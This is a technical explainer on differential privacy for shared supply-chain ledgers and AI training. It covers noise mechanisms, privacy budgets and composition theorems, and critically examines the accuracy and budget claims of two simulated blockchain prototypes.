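# Differential privacy for shared industrial records: noise on query answers and noise in AI training

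## What differential privacy promises about shared records

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single item in the data behind it. To meet the limit, a computation must involve chance, usually by adding a random number, called noise, to the exact result before anyone sees it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for statistical databases, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal recount in the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025). Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since used it.

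Most of that work concerns data about people, but companies have a similar problem with their business records. For example, a retailer might keep its sales records on a permissioned ledger that it shares with its suppliers. A ledger is an append-only store of records, and each participant holds a copy. A permissioned ledger admits only organisations that its operators have approved.

A distributor outside the ledger wants to ask it, for example, how many cases of a product the retailer sold in the north last week. A third firm wants to use the same records to train a model that forecasts demand. The retailer is happy for both to learn about demand in general, but not about particular sales. Business records can also reveal information they don't state directly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Differential Privacy for Industrial Internet of Things* that the pattern and peak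 hours of a plant's electricity use let an outsider infer what it makes and how efficiently.

### Why exact totals leak

Releasing only totals can still reveal an individual order. Suppose the distributor asks for last week's northern sales and gets 48,210 cases, then asks for the same total without one named hotel and gets 47,850. If the hotel placed a single order, that order was for 360 cases.

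Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack and explain why the obvious defenses fail. Requiring every query to cover many records does not help, because both queries above cover thousands. Checking each new query against the earlier ones and refusing the dangerous ones also fails, because a refusal can itself reveal information. If the query language is rich enough, there may also be no procedure that decides whether two queries form an attack.

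Sometimes an attacker can learn a person's data just by repeating a query after new records are added. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns $630,000. An append-only ledger is open to the same attack, because when a query is asked on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, any difference between the answers comes only from the records added in between.

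### The definition

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one of them is the other with a single unit of data added or removed. (Some authors let neighbours differ by replacing a unit instead. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same mechanism can have an ε up to twice as large under that convention.) Let M be a mechanism, meaning any randomised computation on the data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

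P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ.

The inequality means that adding or removing one unit of data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to decreases, because the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output is perfectly private but useless, because it cannot depend on the data at all.

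Even a small allowance δ can permit the full exposure of a record. A mechanism that picks one record out of n at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition if δ is at least 1/n. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, therefore advise keeping δ far below 1/n, and note that in the worst case the expected number of exposed records is δ times n. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, that number is a tolerable 0.1 for a ledger of 10,000 records, but 10 for a ledger of a million.

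The protection also depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as "one unit of data", such as one transaction, one text sequence, one customer or one company. The inequality is the same for every unit, but the protection is very different. If the unit is a transaction, the guarantee hides whether the hotel placed that one order, but not that the hotel buys from this retailer every week. A statement like "our system has ε = 1" therefore means little without the unit. The US standards institute NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. The definition doesn't support that claim, because it only bounds a change in probabilities. In March 2025, NIST published its final guidance on judging vendors' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues.

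The guarantee also does not cover harm that a person would have suffered even if their record had been left out. Dwork and Roth's example is a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached that conclusion without his data, so under this definition it did not breach his privacy. Likewise, if the distributor learns from the ledger that demand for ice cream collapses in September, an ice-cream buyer may get worse terms in August, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

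### How much noise an answer needs

The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one unit of data can change the exact answer. For a count of records, the sensitivity is 1. For a total of cases sold, it is the size of the largest possible order, which may have no limit. Systems usually solve this by clipping large orders to a cap. If the cap is 500 cases, any larger order is counted as exactly 500, and the sensitivity is 500. A lower cap requires less noise but distorts the total more.

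The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that decay exponentially on both sides. Its scale is

scale = sensitivity / ε,

and the scale is also the mean absolute error of the answer. It satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

Suppose the distributor asks how many deliveries arrived late last month, and the exact count is 412. With ε = 0.5, the noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2, so the published figure is off by 2 on average and lies within 6 of the exact count 95% of the time (2 × ln 20). If one late delivery were removed, the exact count would be 411. A published figure of 414 is 2 away from 412 and 3 away from 411, so it is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely when the exact count is 412 as when it is 411. No other published figure gives a larger ratio. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 412, but the same noise would make the answer unreliable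 for a small depot with three late deliveries.

The Gaussian mechanism uses the normal distribution and needs δ above zero. The textbook standard deviation is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For the same count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 and a mean absolute error of 7.7. That error is nearly four times that of Laplace noise, so there is no reason to use Gaussian noise for a single count.

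Gaussian noise gives smaller errors than Laplace noise when one record affects many answers at once, because the two mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise scales with the sum of the sizes of the changes across all the answers, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one delivery can shift 100 different counts by 1 each. The sensitivity is then 100 for Laplace noise and 10 for Gaussian noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the mean absolute error per count is 100 with Laplace noise and about 39 with Gaussian noise. Training a model is an extreme case, since one example can change millions of parameters, which is why private training relies on Gaussian noise.

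The proof behind the Gaussian formula covers only ε up to 1, as Fioretto and colleagues note, although both surveys above give the formula without that limit. Borja Balle and Yu-Xiang Wang provide an exact condition that works for any ε. For Laplace noise, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report that textbook code using ordinary floating-point numbers leaves gaps in the set of values it can produce, and an attacker can exploit those gaps to break the privacy guarantee within a few queries.

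### What a given ε means to an attacker

e^ε is a ratio of probabilities, and few people have a feel for those. It helps to turn it into a guessing game. A rival wants to know whether one particular order is on the ledger. Before seeing any output, the rival gives it even odds. How often can the rival be right afterwards?

The rival can go wrong in two ways: by answering "present" when the order is absent (call the probability of this FP), or "absent" when it is present (FN). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the definition is equivalent to a pair of limits on these errors:

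FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ.

Add the two lines and you get (1 + e^ε)(FP + FN) ≥ 2(1 − δ). At even odds the rival is wrong (FP + FN)/2 of the time, so the rival is right at most

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)

of the time. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use this formula to compare privacy methods. It holds however much computing power the rival has, and even if the rival already knows every other record.

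Assuming even odds favors the attacker. For other starting odds, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states that when δ = 0, the output can multiply the odds that the record is present by at most e^ε. The table lists both limits alongside the error of a single count with Laplace noise.

| ε | Mean error of a count | Most often right, from even odds | Highest confidence, from a 1% starting chance |
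|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The guarantee is a real constraint at ε = 1 but rules out little at ε = 8, where it would allow an attacker who began with a 1% suspicion to end up nearly certain. This matters because, according to Karmitsa and colleagues, practitioners usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but often relax it to 10 for deep learning. However, the guarantee gives only an upper limit on what an attacker could learn, and actual attacks may fall well short of it.

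Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove the same limit and then show that it fails when records depend on one another. The mechanism hides the effect of one record, but related records can still give that record away. One sale on a supply-chain ledger, for example, may well leave an order, a shipment, an invoice and a payment. Hiding the invoice does little to hide the sale if the other three still count towards the answers. Humphries and colleagues stress that this does not mean differential privacy is broken. Its inequality still holds, but no longer limits what an attacker can infer.

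### Three rules for working with the guarantee

Privacy losses add up across queries. If a data owner answers one query at ε = 0.3 and another at ε = 0.2 from the same records, the two answers together satisfy ε = 0.5, and the δs add in the same way. An owner can therefore set a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. Tighter rules exist for long runs of queries. If each record can affect only one of the answers, as when the retailer counts late deliveries separately for each depot, the answers together satisfy the largest single ε.

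Later processing of a private output does not weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it never uses the exact records. The distributor can round the noisy counts, replace negative ones with zero, publish them or feed them into a forecasting model.

Groups of records get weaker protection than single records. If a mechanism is ε-private for one record, with δ = 0, it is kε-private for any group of k records. Suppose the hotel has 50 orders on the ledger and the system guarantees ε = 0.1 per order. For the hotel's whole history, ε is 5, and the rival in the guessing game could be right 99.3% of the time. A δ above zero weakens protection further, because it grows by a factor of k·e^(kε). In this example, a δ of 10⁻⁵ per order becomes about 0.07 for the hotel.

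### Where the noise can go

The retailer can add noise to each record before sharing it, so that nobody else holds exact data and the retailer does not have to trust whoever runs the queries. In the classic method, the retailer tosses a coin for each delivery. If it lands heads, the retailer reports truthfully whether the delivery was late. If it lands tails, the retailer tosses again and reports "late" or "on time" according to the second toss. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The analyst knows the odds and can correct for them, but the corrected count is much less accurate than an exact total with Laplace noise added. Over 1,000 deliveries, the corrected count of late ones is off by about 22 on average, compared with 0.9 for Laplace noise at the same ε.

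Noise can also go into training, so that the finished model itself satisfies the definition. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds noise at every step of training. Later processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so the third firm could then publish the model or use it to answer any number of questions.

The noise can instead go on each answer, while the stored records stay exact. The answer may be a count or a trained model's prediction, in which case the method is called private prediction. This query-time noise is the natural fit for the distributor's questions, but it protects the retailer only from those who see the answers and nothing else. A ledger member with a readable copy can look up the hotel's order. The noise also gives no protection if the third firm's training program reads the stored records directly, because the program bypasses the mechanism that adds it. The ε on the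 distributor's queries does not apply to the resulting model.

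## Simulated ledgers that add noise to each answer

Muhammad Islam, Mubashir Husain Rehmani and Jinjun Chen have built two prototypes that add noise to query answers from a supply-chain ledger much like the retailer's. *Differential Privacy-based Permissioned Blockchain for Private Data Sharing in Industrial IoT* (2021) describes the first, DH-IIoT. *Differentially Private Enhanced Permissioned Blockchain for Private Data Sharing in Industrial IoT* (2022, published in *Information Sciences* in 2024) describes its successor, EDH-IIoT, which also reuses old answers and tracks the privacy budget. Both sets of results come from simulated networks with invented purchases, so they are evidence about the designs and not about any company's real data.

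### The path of a query

Both prototypes run on Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned ledgers. Each organisation runs one or more peers, computers that hold a copy of the ledger. Organisations that want to keep their dealings private from the rest of the network can form a channel with its own ledger, which only members can read. In the EDH-IIoT paper's example, a retailer shares a channel with one distributor, and a competing distributor, which is not a member, wants totals from the channel's ledger.

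The competitor's software sends a request to one of the retailer's peers, calling a function in the chaincode. Chaincode is Fabric's name for a smart contract, a program that members install on their peers. In DH-IIoT and EDH-IIoT, the chaincode computes the exact total and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution. The peer signs the noisy answer, a step called endorsement, and returns it. An ordering service then packs the request and the noisy answer into a block, and every peer checks the block and appends it to its copy of the ledger. Payments and other ordinary transactions receive no noise.

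Adding the noise at the peer is sensible because the exact total never leaves the peer, so neither the competitor nor the ordering service sees it. The simulated network could process about 30 noisy queries a second.

### Reusing answers and tracking the budget

DH-IIoT draws new noise for every query, so an attacker can average out most of the noise by asking the same question many times. At ε = 0.5, a single answer in the simulation is off by 200 items on average, while the mean of 150 answers is off by only about 18. A rival who knows all but one of a customer's purchases could then work out the size of the last one to within about 18 items. The rival doesn't need to ask the same company twice, because every channel member holds the same records and can answer the question.

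EDH-IIoT's first algorithm closes this gap. When a query arrives, the chaincode searches the ledger for an earlier query with the same attributes, such as the colour of the product. If one matches exactly, it returns the stored noisy answer. The rival learns nothing new from the repeat, so it causes no further privacy loss. Every member's copy of the ledger holds the stored answer, so asking a second member doesn't help either. This defends against averaging identical queries, but a later section covers attacks that work on stored noisy answers.

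The second algorithm handles new queries. It looks up the ε that the retailer has assigned to the requester, checks that some budget remains, computes the total and adds the noise. It then subtracts that ε from the budget and writes the query, its ε and the remaining budget to the ledger. The retailer can treat all requesters alike or give a trusted manufacturer a larger ε than a distributor with a bad record. Since the ledger is append-only and each member has a copy, members can audit how the budget was used, and the retailer can't later understate how much it has released.

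However, the matching rule in the first algorithm does not check who is asking. If the manufacturer has already received an answer at ε = 0.12, a distrusted distributor who asks the same question gets that same answer, even if the retailer meant to give the distributor only ε = 0.01.

The rule also doesn't check whether the ledger has grown. If a customer buys 80 items on Tuesday, a query on Wednesday can return Monday's total. EDH-IIoT adapts its reuse scheme from *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Saving and Tracking Differential-Privacy Cost* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). The original scheme stores a hash of the dataset with each answer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data change, so it shows which answers belong to the current data. On a busy ledger, though, every sale would change the fingerprint, and few old answers would be reusable. Queries with fixed dates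 would work better, because new sales don't change last month's total.

The second algorithm also subtracts more from the privacy budget than it needs to. When it answers queries for two different customers' totals, it subtracts both ε values. The totals share no purchases, so answering both uses only the larger of the two values.

### The test and its results

Islam and colleagues filled the ledger with 500 purchases by five invented customers: Bob, Claire, David, Ali and Alice. Each purchase was for 1 to 100 items of a product in one of seven colours. The network had two organisations with one peer each. The query asked how many items a named customer had bought in total. Removing one purchase can lower that total by at most 100, so the sensitivity is 100.

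For DH-IIoT, the average relative error fell from 3.85% at ε = 0.5 to about 0.75% at ε = 2.5. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.15% at ε = 0.5 is 100% minus the 3.85% error. For EDH-IIoT, Islam and colleagues sent 150 queries at each of five settings and reported accuracy rising from 97.05% at ε = 1 to 99.43% at ε = 5.

A separate EDH-IIoT test measured how much privacy budget 155 queries used, each with a random ε between 0.01 and 0.12. The queries used a total ε of 8.9 without reuse and 5.7 with reuse, a reduction of 36%.

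Neither paper reports how often an attacker succeeds. Their privacy tests compare noisy answers with exact ones, which shows that noise is present but not how much a rival could still infer.

### Why the answers look accurate

The following calculation is not in either paper, but it uses their settings to check these figures against the noise formula. Five customers make 500 purchases, or about 100 each. If every purchase size from 1 to 100 items is equally likely, the average purchase is 50.5 items and each customer's total is about 5,050.

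At ε = 0.5, the noise averages 100/0.5 = 200 items. An error of 200 in a total of 5,050 is 4.0%, close to the reported 3.85%. At ε = 2.5, the same calculation gives 0.8%, and the reported error is about 0.75%. The DH-IIoT prototype therefore adds about the right amount of noise.

But the 96% accuracy mostly reflects how much each invented customer bought, because the noise stays the same size whatever the total is. The error would be 79% for a customer with five purchases, whose total would be about 250, and 0.4% for a customer with 1,000 purchases.

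The EDH-IIoT figures are harder to explain. The paper defines ε as the budget for all queries and, for equally trusted requesters, splits it evenly among the queries. With a budget of 1 and 150 queries, each query gets 1/150. The noise then has scale 15,000, about three times the total it is meant to hide. The table compares the reported errors with those the formula predicts for a total of 5,050.

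| Stated ε | Reported error | Reported accuracy | Predicted error, ε split over 150 queries | Predicted error, full ε per query | Predicted error, half of ε per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85% | 97.05% | 297% | 1.98% | 3.96% |
| 2 | 1.87% | 98.55% | 149% | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| 3 | 1.29% | 99.03% | 99% | 0.66% | 1.32% |
| 4 | 0.96% | 99.27% | 74% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 5 | 0.77% | 99.43% | 59% | 0.40% | 0.79% |

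The reported errors are far from those for a split budget. They fit a system that used about half of the stated ε on every query. The 3.85% error at ε = 1 is exactly the error that DH-IIoT had at ε = 0.5. The accuracy column also doesn't equal 100% minus the error column. An error of 3.85% would mean 96.15% accuracy, not the reported 97.05%.

If 150 queries each use an ε of 0.5, the paper's own rule of adding them up gives a total ε of 75, not 1. Different customers' totals share no purchases, so the total ε falls to 15 if the queries are spread evenly over the five customers. Better accounting can lower the total for the same 150 queries, but not close to 1.

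The total ε would have been 1, as claimed, if the system had reused its noisy answers. With only five customers to ask about, it could have drawn noise five times, at ε = 1 each, and returned stored answers to the other 145 queries. The expected error would have been about 2%. However, according to the paper, the noise in the test that compares noisy answers with exact ones came from the second algorithm, which draws fresh noise.

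The 97% accuracy and the 36% saving also come from tests with very different noise, although the paper's abstract presents them together. The average ε in the 155-query test was 8.9/155, or about 0.057. At that ε, the noise averages about 1,740 items, and the error on a customer's total would be about 34%. At the lowest setting, ε = 0.01, the noise would be about twice the total. Even with reuse, the queries used 5.7 of the privacy budget, more than the largest budget in the accuracy test. With a budget of 5, the system would have started refusing new queries before the test ended.

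### Hiding a purchase or hiding a customer

A sensitivity of 100 protects a single purchase but not Bob's full purchase history, because he made about 100 purchases of up to 100 items each. To protect him as a customer, the system would need a sensitivity of 10,000 and, at ε = 0.5, noise with an average size of 20,000.

| Unit of privacy | Sensitivity | Average noise at ε = 0.5 | Error in one customer's total (5,050) | Error in the whole ledger's total (25,250) |
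|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase | 100 | 200 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| One customer with 100 purchases | 10,000 | 20,000 | 396% | 79% |

By the rule for groups of records, ε = 0.5 for each purchase becomes ε = 50 for a customer with 100 purchases.

Islam and colleagues nevertheless write that DH-IIoT avoids exposing individual spending trends. Their own test query contradicts this, because it returns the amount a named customer has bought, usually to within a few per cent of the true figure. A rival can use such a query to find out whether Bob is a big customer.

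Protecting whole customers is practical when a query covers enough of them. If the ledger held 5,000 customers like Bob, their total would be about 25 million items, and noise of 20,000 would change it by less than 0.1%. But a total for one named customer can't be both accurate and private for that customer, however the system generates its noise.

The sensitivity of 100 also assumes that no purchase exceeds 100 items, but neither design enforces that cap. The simulated purchases stay within it because the test generates them that way. On a real ledger, someone could order 5,000 items, and the noise would no longer hide the order. The chaincode would need to clip each purchase to 100 items before adding it to the total.

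For counts, on the other hand, the sensitivity setting is too high. EDH-IIoT accepts both counting and sum queries, but its second algorithm, as printed, uses a sensitivity of 100 for both. Counts need a sensitivity of only 1, so the noise added to them is 100 times larger than necessary. In the paper's example, noise changes a count of 500 discounted purchases to 502. At ε = 1, the printed algorithm would change the count by 100 on average.

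### Overspending and conflicting answers

EDH-IIoT's budget check tests only whether the remaining budget is above zero. If 0.01 remains and the next query needs 0.12, the system still answers it and exceeds the budget by 0.11. Larger queries could exceed it by much more. The paper's text requires the total to stay within the budget, so this looks like a mistake in the algorithm. An easy fix, which Zhao and colleagues use, is to subtract the query's amount first and refuse the query if the result is negative.

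A harder problem is that the peer releases the answer before the ledger records the privacy budget used. In an older version of Hyperledger Fabric's *Transaction Flow*, which is closer to the software in these tests, the requester's application receives the answer and then forwards the transaction to the ordering service. EDH-IIoT follows the same sequence. A dishonest requester could therefore read the answer, never forward the transaction and ask again. The ledger would have no answer to reuse and no record of the budget used, so the averaging attack would work again.

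Honest requesters can cause a similar gap by accident. According to the current version of Hyperledger Fabric's *Transaction Flow*, the network rejects a transaction if the values it read have since changed. Suppose two queries arrive together and both read a remaining budget of 0.5. Both requesters get answers, but the ledger accepts only the first update, so it never records the budget used by the second answer. To prevent both problems, the retailer would have to hold back each answer until the ledger has recorded how much budget that answer uses.

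Random noise also conflicts with how Fabric checks results. Members of a channel can require several peers to run the same request, and the transaction goes ahead only if their responses match. Two peers that each draw their own noise will almost always return different answers. *Non determinism in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Replication* describes this as a general difficulty, because systems that keep identical copies traditionally need programs that always give the same output, and random-number generators do not.

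Islam and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring only one of the two peers to endorse an answer. This gives up a main benefit of a shared ledger, because no second organisation checks the result. A retailer's peer could add too little noise or return a false total, and the other members would have no second answer to compare it with. The peers could instead generate identical noise from a shared secret number. Anyone outside the channel who learned that number could subtract the noise, so the number would need as much protection as the records.

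### Other ledgers with noisy answers

Zhao and colleagues reuse answers in a more refined way, with a system that runs on the public blockchain platform Ethereum and uses Gaussian noise. If a new request allows more noise than the stored answer contains, the system adds the extra noise to that answer without using any more of the privacy budget. If the request needs less noise, the system reuses part of the old noise and uses only as much of the budget as the reduction in noise requires.

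For example, suppose the stored answer has noise with standard deviation 2 and the new request needs 1. In this scheme, the privacy budget an answer uses is proportional to 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the old answer used 1/4 and a fresh one would use 1. The system keeps a quarter of the old noise, adds some new noise and deducts 3/4 from the budget. The two answers together use 1, the same as the more accurate answer alone. This would also fix EDH-IIoT's problem with distrusted requesters, since they would receive the old answer with extra noise.

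In a test with 5,000 US census survey records, Zhao and colleagues sent 150 requests drawn from five types of query. Reuse consumed about 52% less of the privacy budget, with similar errors. The savings depend mostly on how often a test repeats its questions. Islam, Rehmani and Chen (2022) simulated the same method on ten queries in *An Optimized Privacy-Utility Trade-off Framework for Differentially Private Data Sharing*, and it typically saved only 10%. They acknowledge that reuse helps little when few queries repeat. Zhao and colleagues also accept that a dataset can't support many different queries, and suggest offering analysts a fixed set.

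The *Optimized Privacy-Utility* design also tries to use less of the privacy budget on new queries. The requester states the accuracy it needs, and the system lowers ε until the answer is just accurate enough. Large totals need a smaller ε for the same relative error, so they use less of the budget. In one simulation of ten counting queries, the budget used fell from 5 to 3.12.

The system uses the exact answer to choose ε and then publishes ε on the ledger, so a reader can use ε to estimate the exact answer. Suppose the ledger shows a count with ε = 0.01, and the requested accuracy and tolerance imply that the search stopped at an error of 3%. The average noise is 1/0.01 = 100. If that is 3% of the exact count, the count must be near 3,300. The system doesn't count this leak against the privacy budget, so the ε it reports understates the privacy loss.

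*Differentially private data sharing in Cloud Federation with blockchain* (Yang, Margheri and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier Hyperledger prototype that also used smart contracts to control the privacy budget. Zhao and colleagues argue that its algorithm is not differentially private at all, because some outputs are possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour. Anyone who sees such an output can rule out the neighbour. Even when a ledger proves that a system recorded ε = 0.1 for a query, the noise may not have provided that level of privacy.

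Petru-Rosu, Tataru and colleagues (2024), in *MedTech Chain*, built a Fabric prototype for hospitals' records of their medical devices. Laplace noise added 0.17 milliseconds to a query time of 243 milliseconds, so computing the noise is no obstacle. They left the choice of ε to future users and describe no budget tracking. They acknowledge that hospitals on the network can still read one another's exact records. They suggest encrypting the records in a form that still allows calculations, but estimate that this would increase each record from about 300 bytes to 8,704.

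## Proofs about privacy loss over repeated queries

Adding up the ε values of repeated queries always gives a valid upper bound on total privacy loss, but keeping that sum low takes a lot of noise. If a distributor asks for one customer's running total on 150 successive days and the retailer wants a total ε of 1, simple addition requires Laplace noise of scale 15,000, as in the simulated ledger. That is about three times the customer's total of 5,050. Proofs published since 2010 show that the retailer can add much less noise if it accepts a small δ.

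### Why the losses partly cancel

In the late-deliveries example, the count is 412 with one particular delivery and 411 without it, and the published figure includes Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The privacy loss of a published figure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under 412 to its probability under 411. A figure of 414 has a loss of 0.5, so it is evidence that the delivery is on the ledger. A figure of 409 has a loss of −0.5, so it wrongly suggests to the rival that the delivery is not on the ledger.

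If the delivery is on the ledger, the noise is positive half the time, which gives the maximum loss of 0.5. About 30% of the time the loss is −0.5, and otherwise it lies in between. The average loss is only 0.107.

Adding up ε values assumes that every answer has the largest possible loss. Steinke (2022) points out in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that this is rare. With Laplace noise on k answers, the total reaches its maximum only if all k noise values fall on the same side, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 150 answers, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

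For small ε, the average loss from a Laplace answer is about ε²/2. Over 100 answers at ε = 0.1, the worst possible total loss is 10, but the average total is 0.48, with a standard deviation of about 1. The average total grows in proportion to the number of queries, but each query adds little. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of queries, because positive and negative losses offset each other.

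None of this helps if δ must be zero, because the definition then applies to even an event with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. Steinke shows that simple addition is exact in that case. The privacy loss reaches the full sum for some pairs of datasets, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller total. A δ above zero lets the retailer ignore the rarest outcomes.

### The advanced composition theorem

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this into a general theorem in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010). If each of k answers is (ε, δ)-private, then for any δ′ above zero, all of them together satisfy

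total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1), with total δ = kδ + δ′.

The square-root term covers the random spread in the loss. The other term is an upper limit on the average loss, which Dwork and colleagues prove is at most ε(e^ε − 1) per answer.

For the 150 running totals, with δ = 0 for each answer and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, a total ε of 1 allows an ε of about 0.015 per answer. This lowers the Laplace scale from 15,000 to 6,665.

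The theorem does not help with short runs of queries. At a total ε of 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a lower total than simple addition only from about 30 queries. It also does not help when each answer has a large ε. For ten answers with ε = 1 each, simple addition gives a total of 10 and the theorem gives 34, so the data owner should use 10.

The proof covers an attacker who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers and who can query different databases. In a supply chain, the same purchase may appear in both the retailer's ledger and a manufacturer's sales system, and the theorem bounds what an attacker can learn from the two together.

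*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* later gave the exact total privacy loss for k answers when only ε and δ are known for each one. Improving on that total requires more information about the noise. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how stating two limits for each query, instead of one, can tighten the total. Most modern privacy accountants track the loss in even more detail.

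### What later accountants track

Rényi differential privacy limits an average that gives extra weight to large losses. If Z is the random privacy loss, the quantity is

ln(average of e^((λ−1)Z)) / (λ − 1),

where λ is any number above 1. A higher λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. For each λ, the limits for successive queries simply add up. An accountant keeps running totals for many values of λ, converts each total to an ε at the end, and reports the smallest.

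Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, replaces that list with one number, ρ. It requires the quantity above to be at most ρλ for every λ. An answer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has

ρ = sensitivity² / (2σ²).

The ρ values add up over queries, and the total converts back to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Here, four times as many queries give four times the ρ but only about twice the ε, which shows the square-root growth. Zhao and colleagues' ledger tracks budget in much the same way, with each answer using an amount proportional to 1 divided by the variance. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), the paper that defined zCDP, notes that the 2010 proof already used essentially the same reasoning.

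Gaussian differential privacy describes the loss through a guessing game. A mechanism is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or at μ, both with standard deviation 1. For one answer with Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by σ. For several answers, the squares add up:

total μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

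For Gaussian noise this is exact, so it wastes no privacy. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the matching exact conversion. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Some systems mix several kinds of noise, or use a random sample of the records for each answer, as private training does. A single number such as μ can then greatly understate the privacy gained. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*. If one noisy answer includes a record only with some small probability, the smallest valid μ is the same as if the record were always included.

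Numerical accountants avoid this by storing the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. They divide the possible losses into a fine grid, record the probability of each, and combine the distributions of successive queries. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) combines them quickly with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm. Rounding losses to the grid introduces a small, controllable error. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that rounding every loss up gives an upper limit on δ, and rounding every loss down gives a lower limit.

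These programs are still getting faster. For one sampling scheme used in training, halving the error used to make the computation take four times as long. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) gives a method that takes slightly more than twice as long.

### The 150 ledger queries under better accounting

The table applies each method to the 150 running totals, with a total ε of 1, a sensitivity of 100 and, except for simple addition, a δ of 10⁻⁶. A purchase made before the first day is the worst case for privacy because it counts in all 150 answers. The figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

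| Accounting | Noise | Mean error (items) | Error in a total of 5,050 | Total needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Laplace, scale 15,000 | 15,000 | 297% | 300,000 |
| Advanced composition | Laplace, scale 6,665 | 6,665 | 132% | 133,000 |
| zCDP, conversion above | Gaussian, σ ≈ 6,550 | 5,230 | 104% | 105,000 |
| zCDP, tighter conversion | Gaussian, σ ≈ 5,550 | 4,430 | 88% | 89,000 |
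| Gaussian DP, exact | Gaussian, σ ≈ 5,170 | 4,130 | 82% | 83,000 |

In the third row, the conversion formula gives a total ρ of about 0.0175 at ε = 1. Dividing that by 150 and solving for σ gives 6,550. The mean absolute error of Gaussian noise is about 0.8 times σ, or about 5,200 here. The fourth row uses the same ρ accounting but a more precise conversion to ε, which Terada and colleagues list. The conversion alone lowers the error by 15%.

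Better accounting cuts the mean error from 15,000 to 4,130, but an 82% error is still useless for planning deliveries. Further improvements in accounting can't reduce it, because the last row is already exact for independent Gaussian noise. To reduce the error, the retailer would have to ask for fewer answers, accept less privacy, use a different kind of mechanism or have more data. At about 50 items per purchase, a total of 83,000 would require some 1,600 purchases by this customer instead of 100.

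The advantage of exact Gaussian accounting over simple addition grows with the number of queries. Going from 150 to 600 answers multiplies the error by four under simple addition, but only by two under the Gaussian method.

### When the budget depends on the answers

An analyst rarely knows all the questions in advance. If northern sales look odd, the distributor may ask about individual products next. The theorems above allow such follow-up questions, but they require the number of queries and each query's ε and δ to be fixed at the start, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*.

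Real analysts often break that condition. Suppose the distributor asks about one depot after another until a noisy count of late deliveries exceeds 50. That might take three queries or three hundred, so nobody can state a total ε beforehand. Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the ε values after the distributor stops gives a valid bound on privacy loss, but that putting them into the advanced composition theorem does not.

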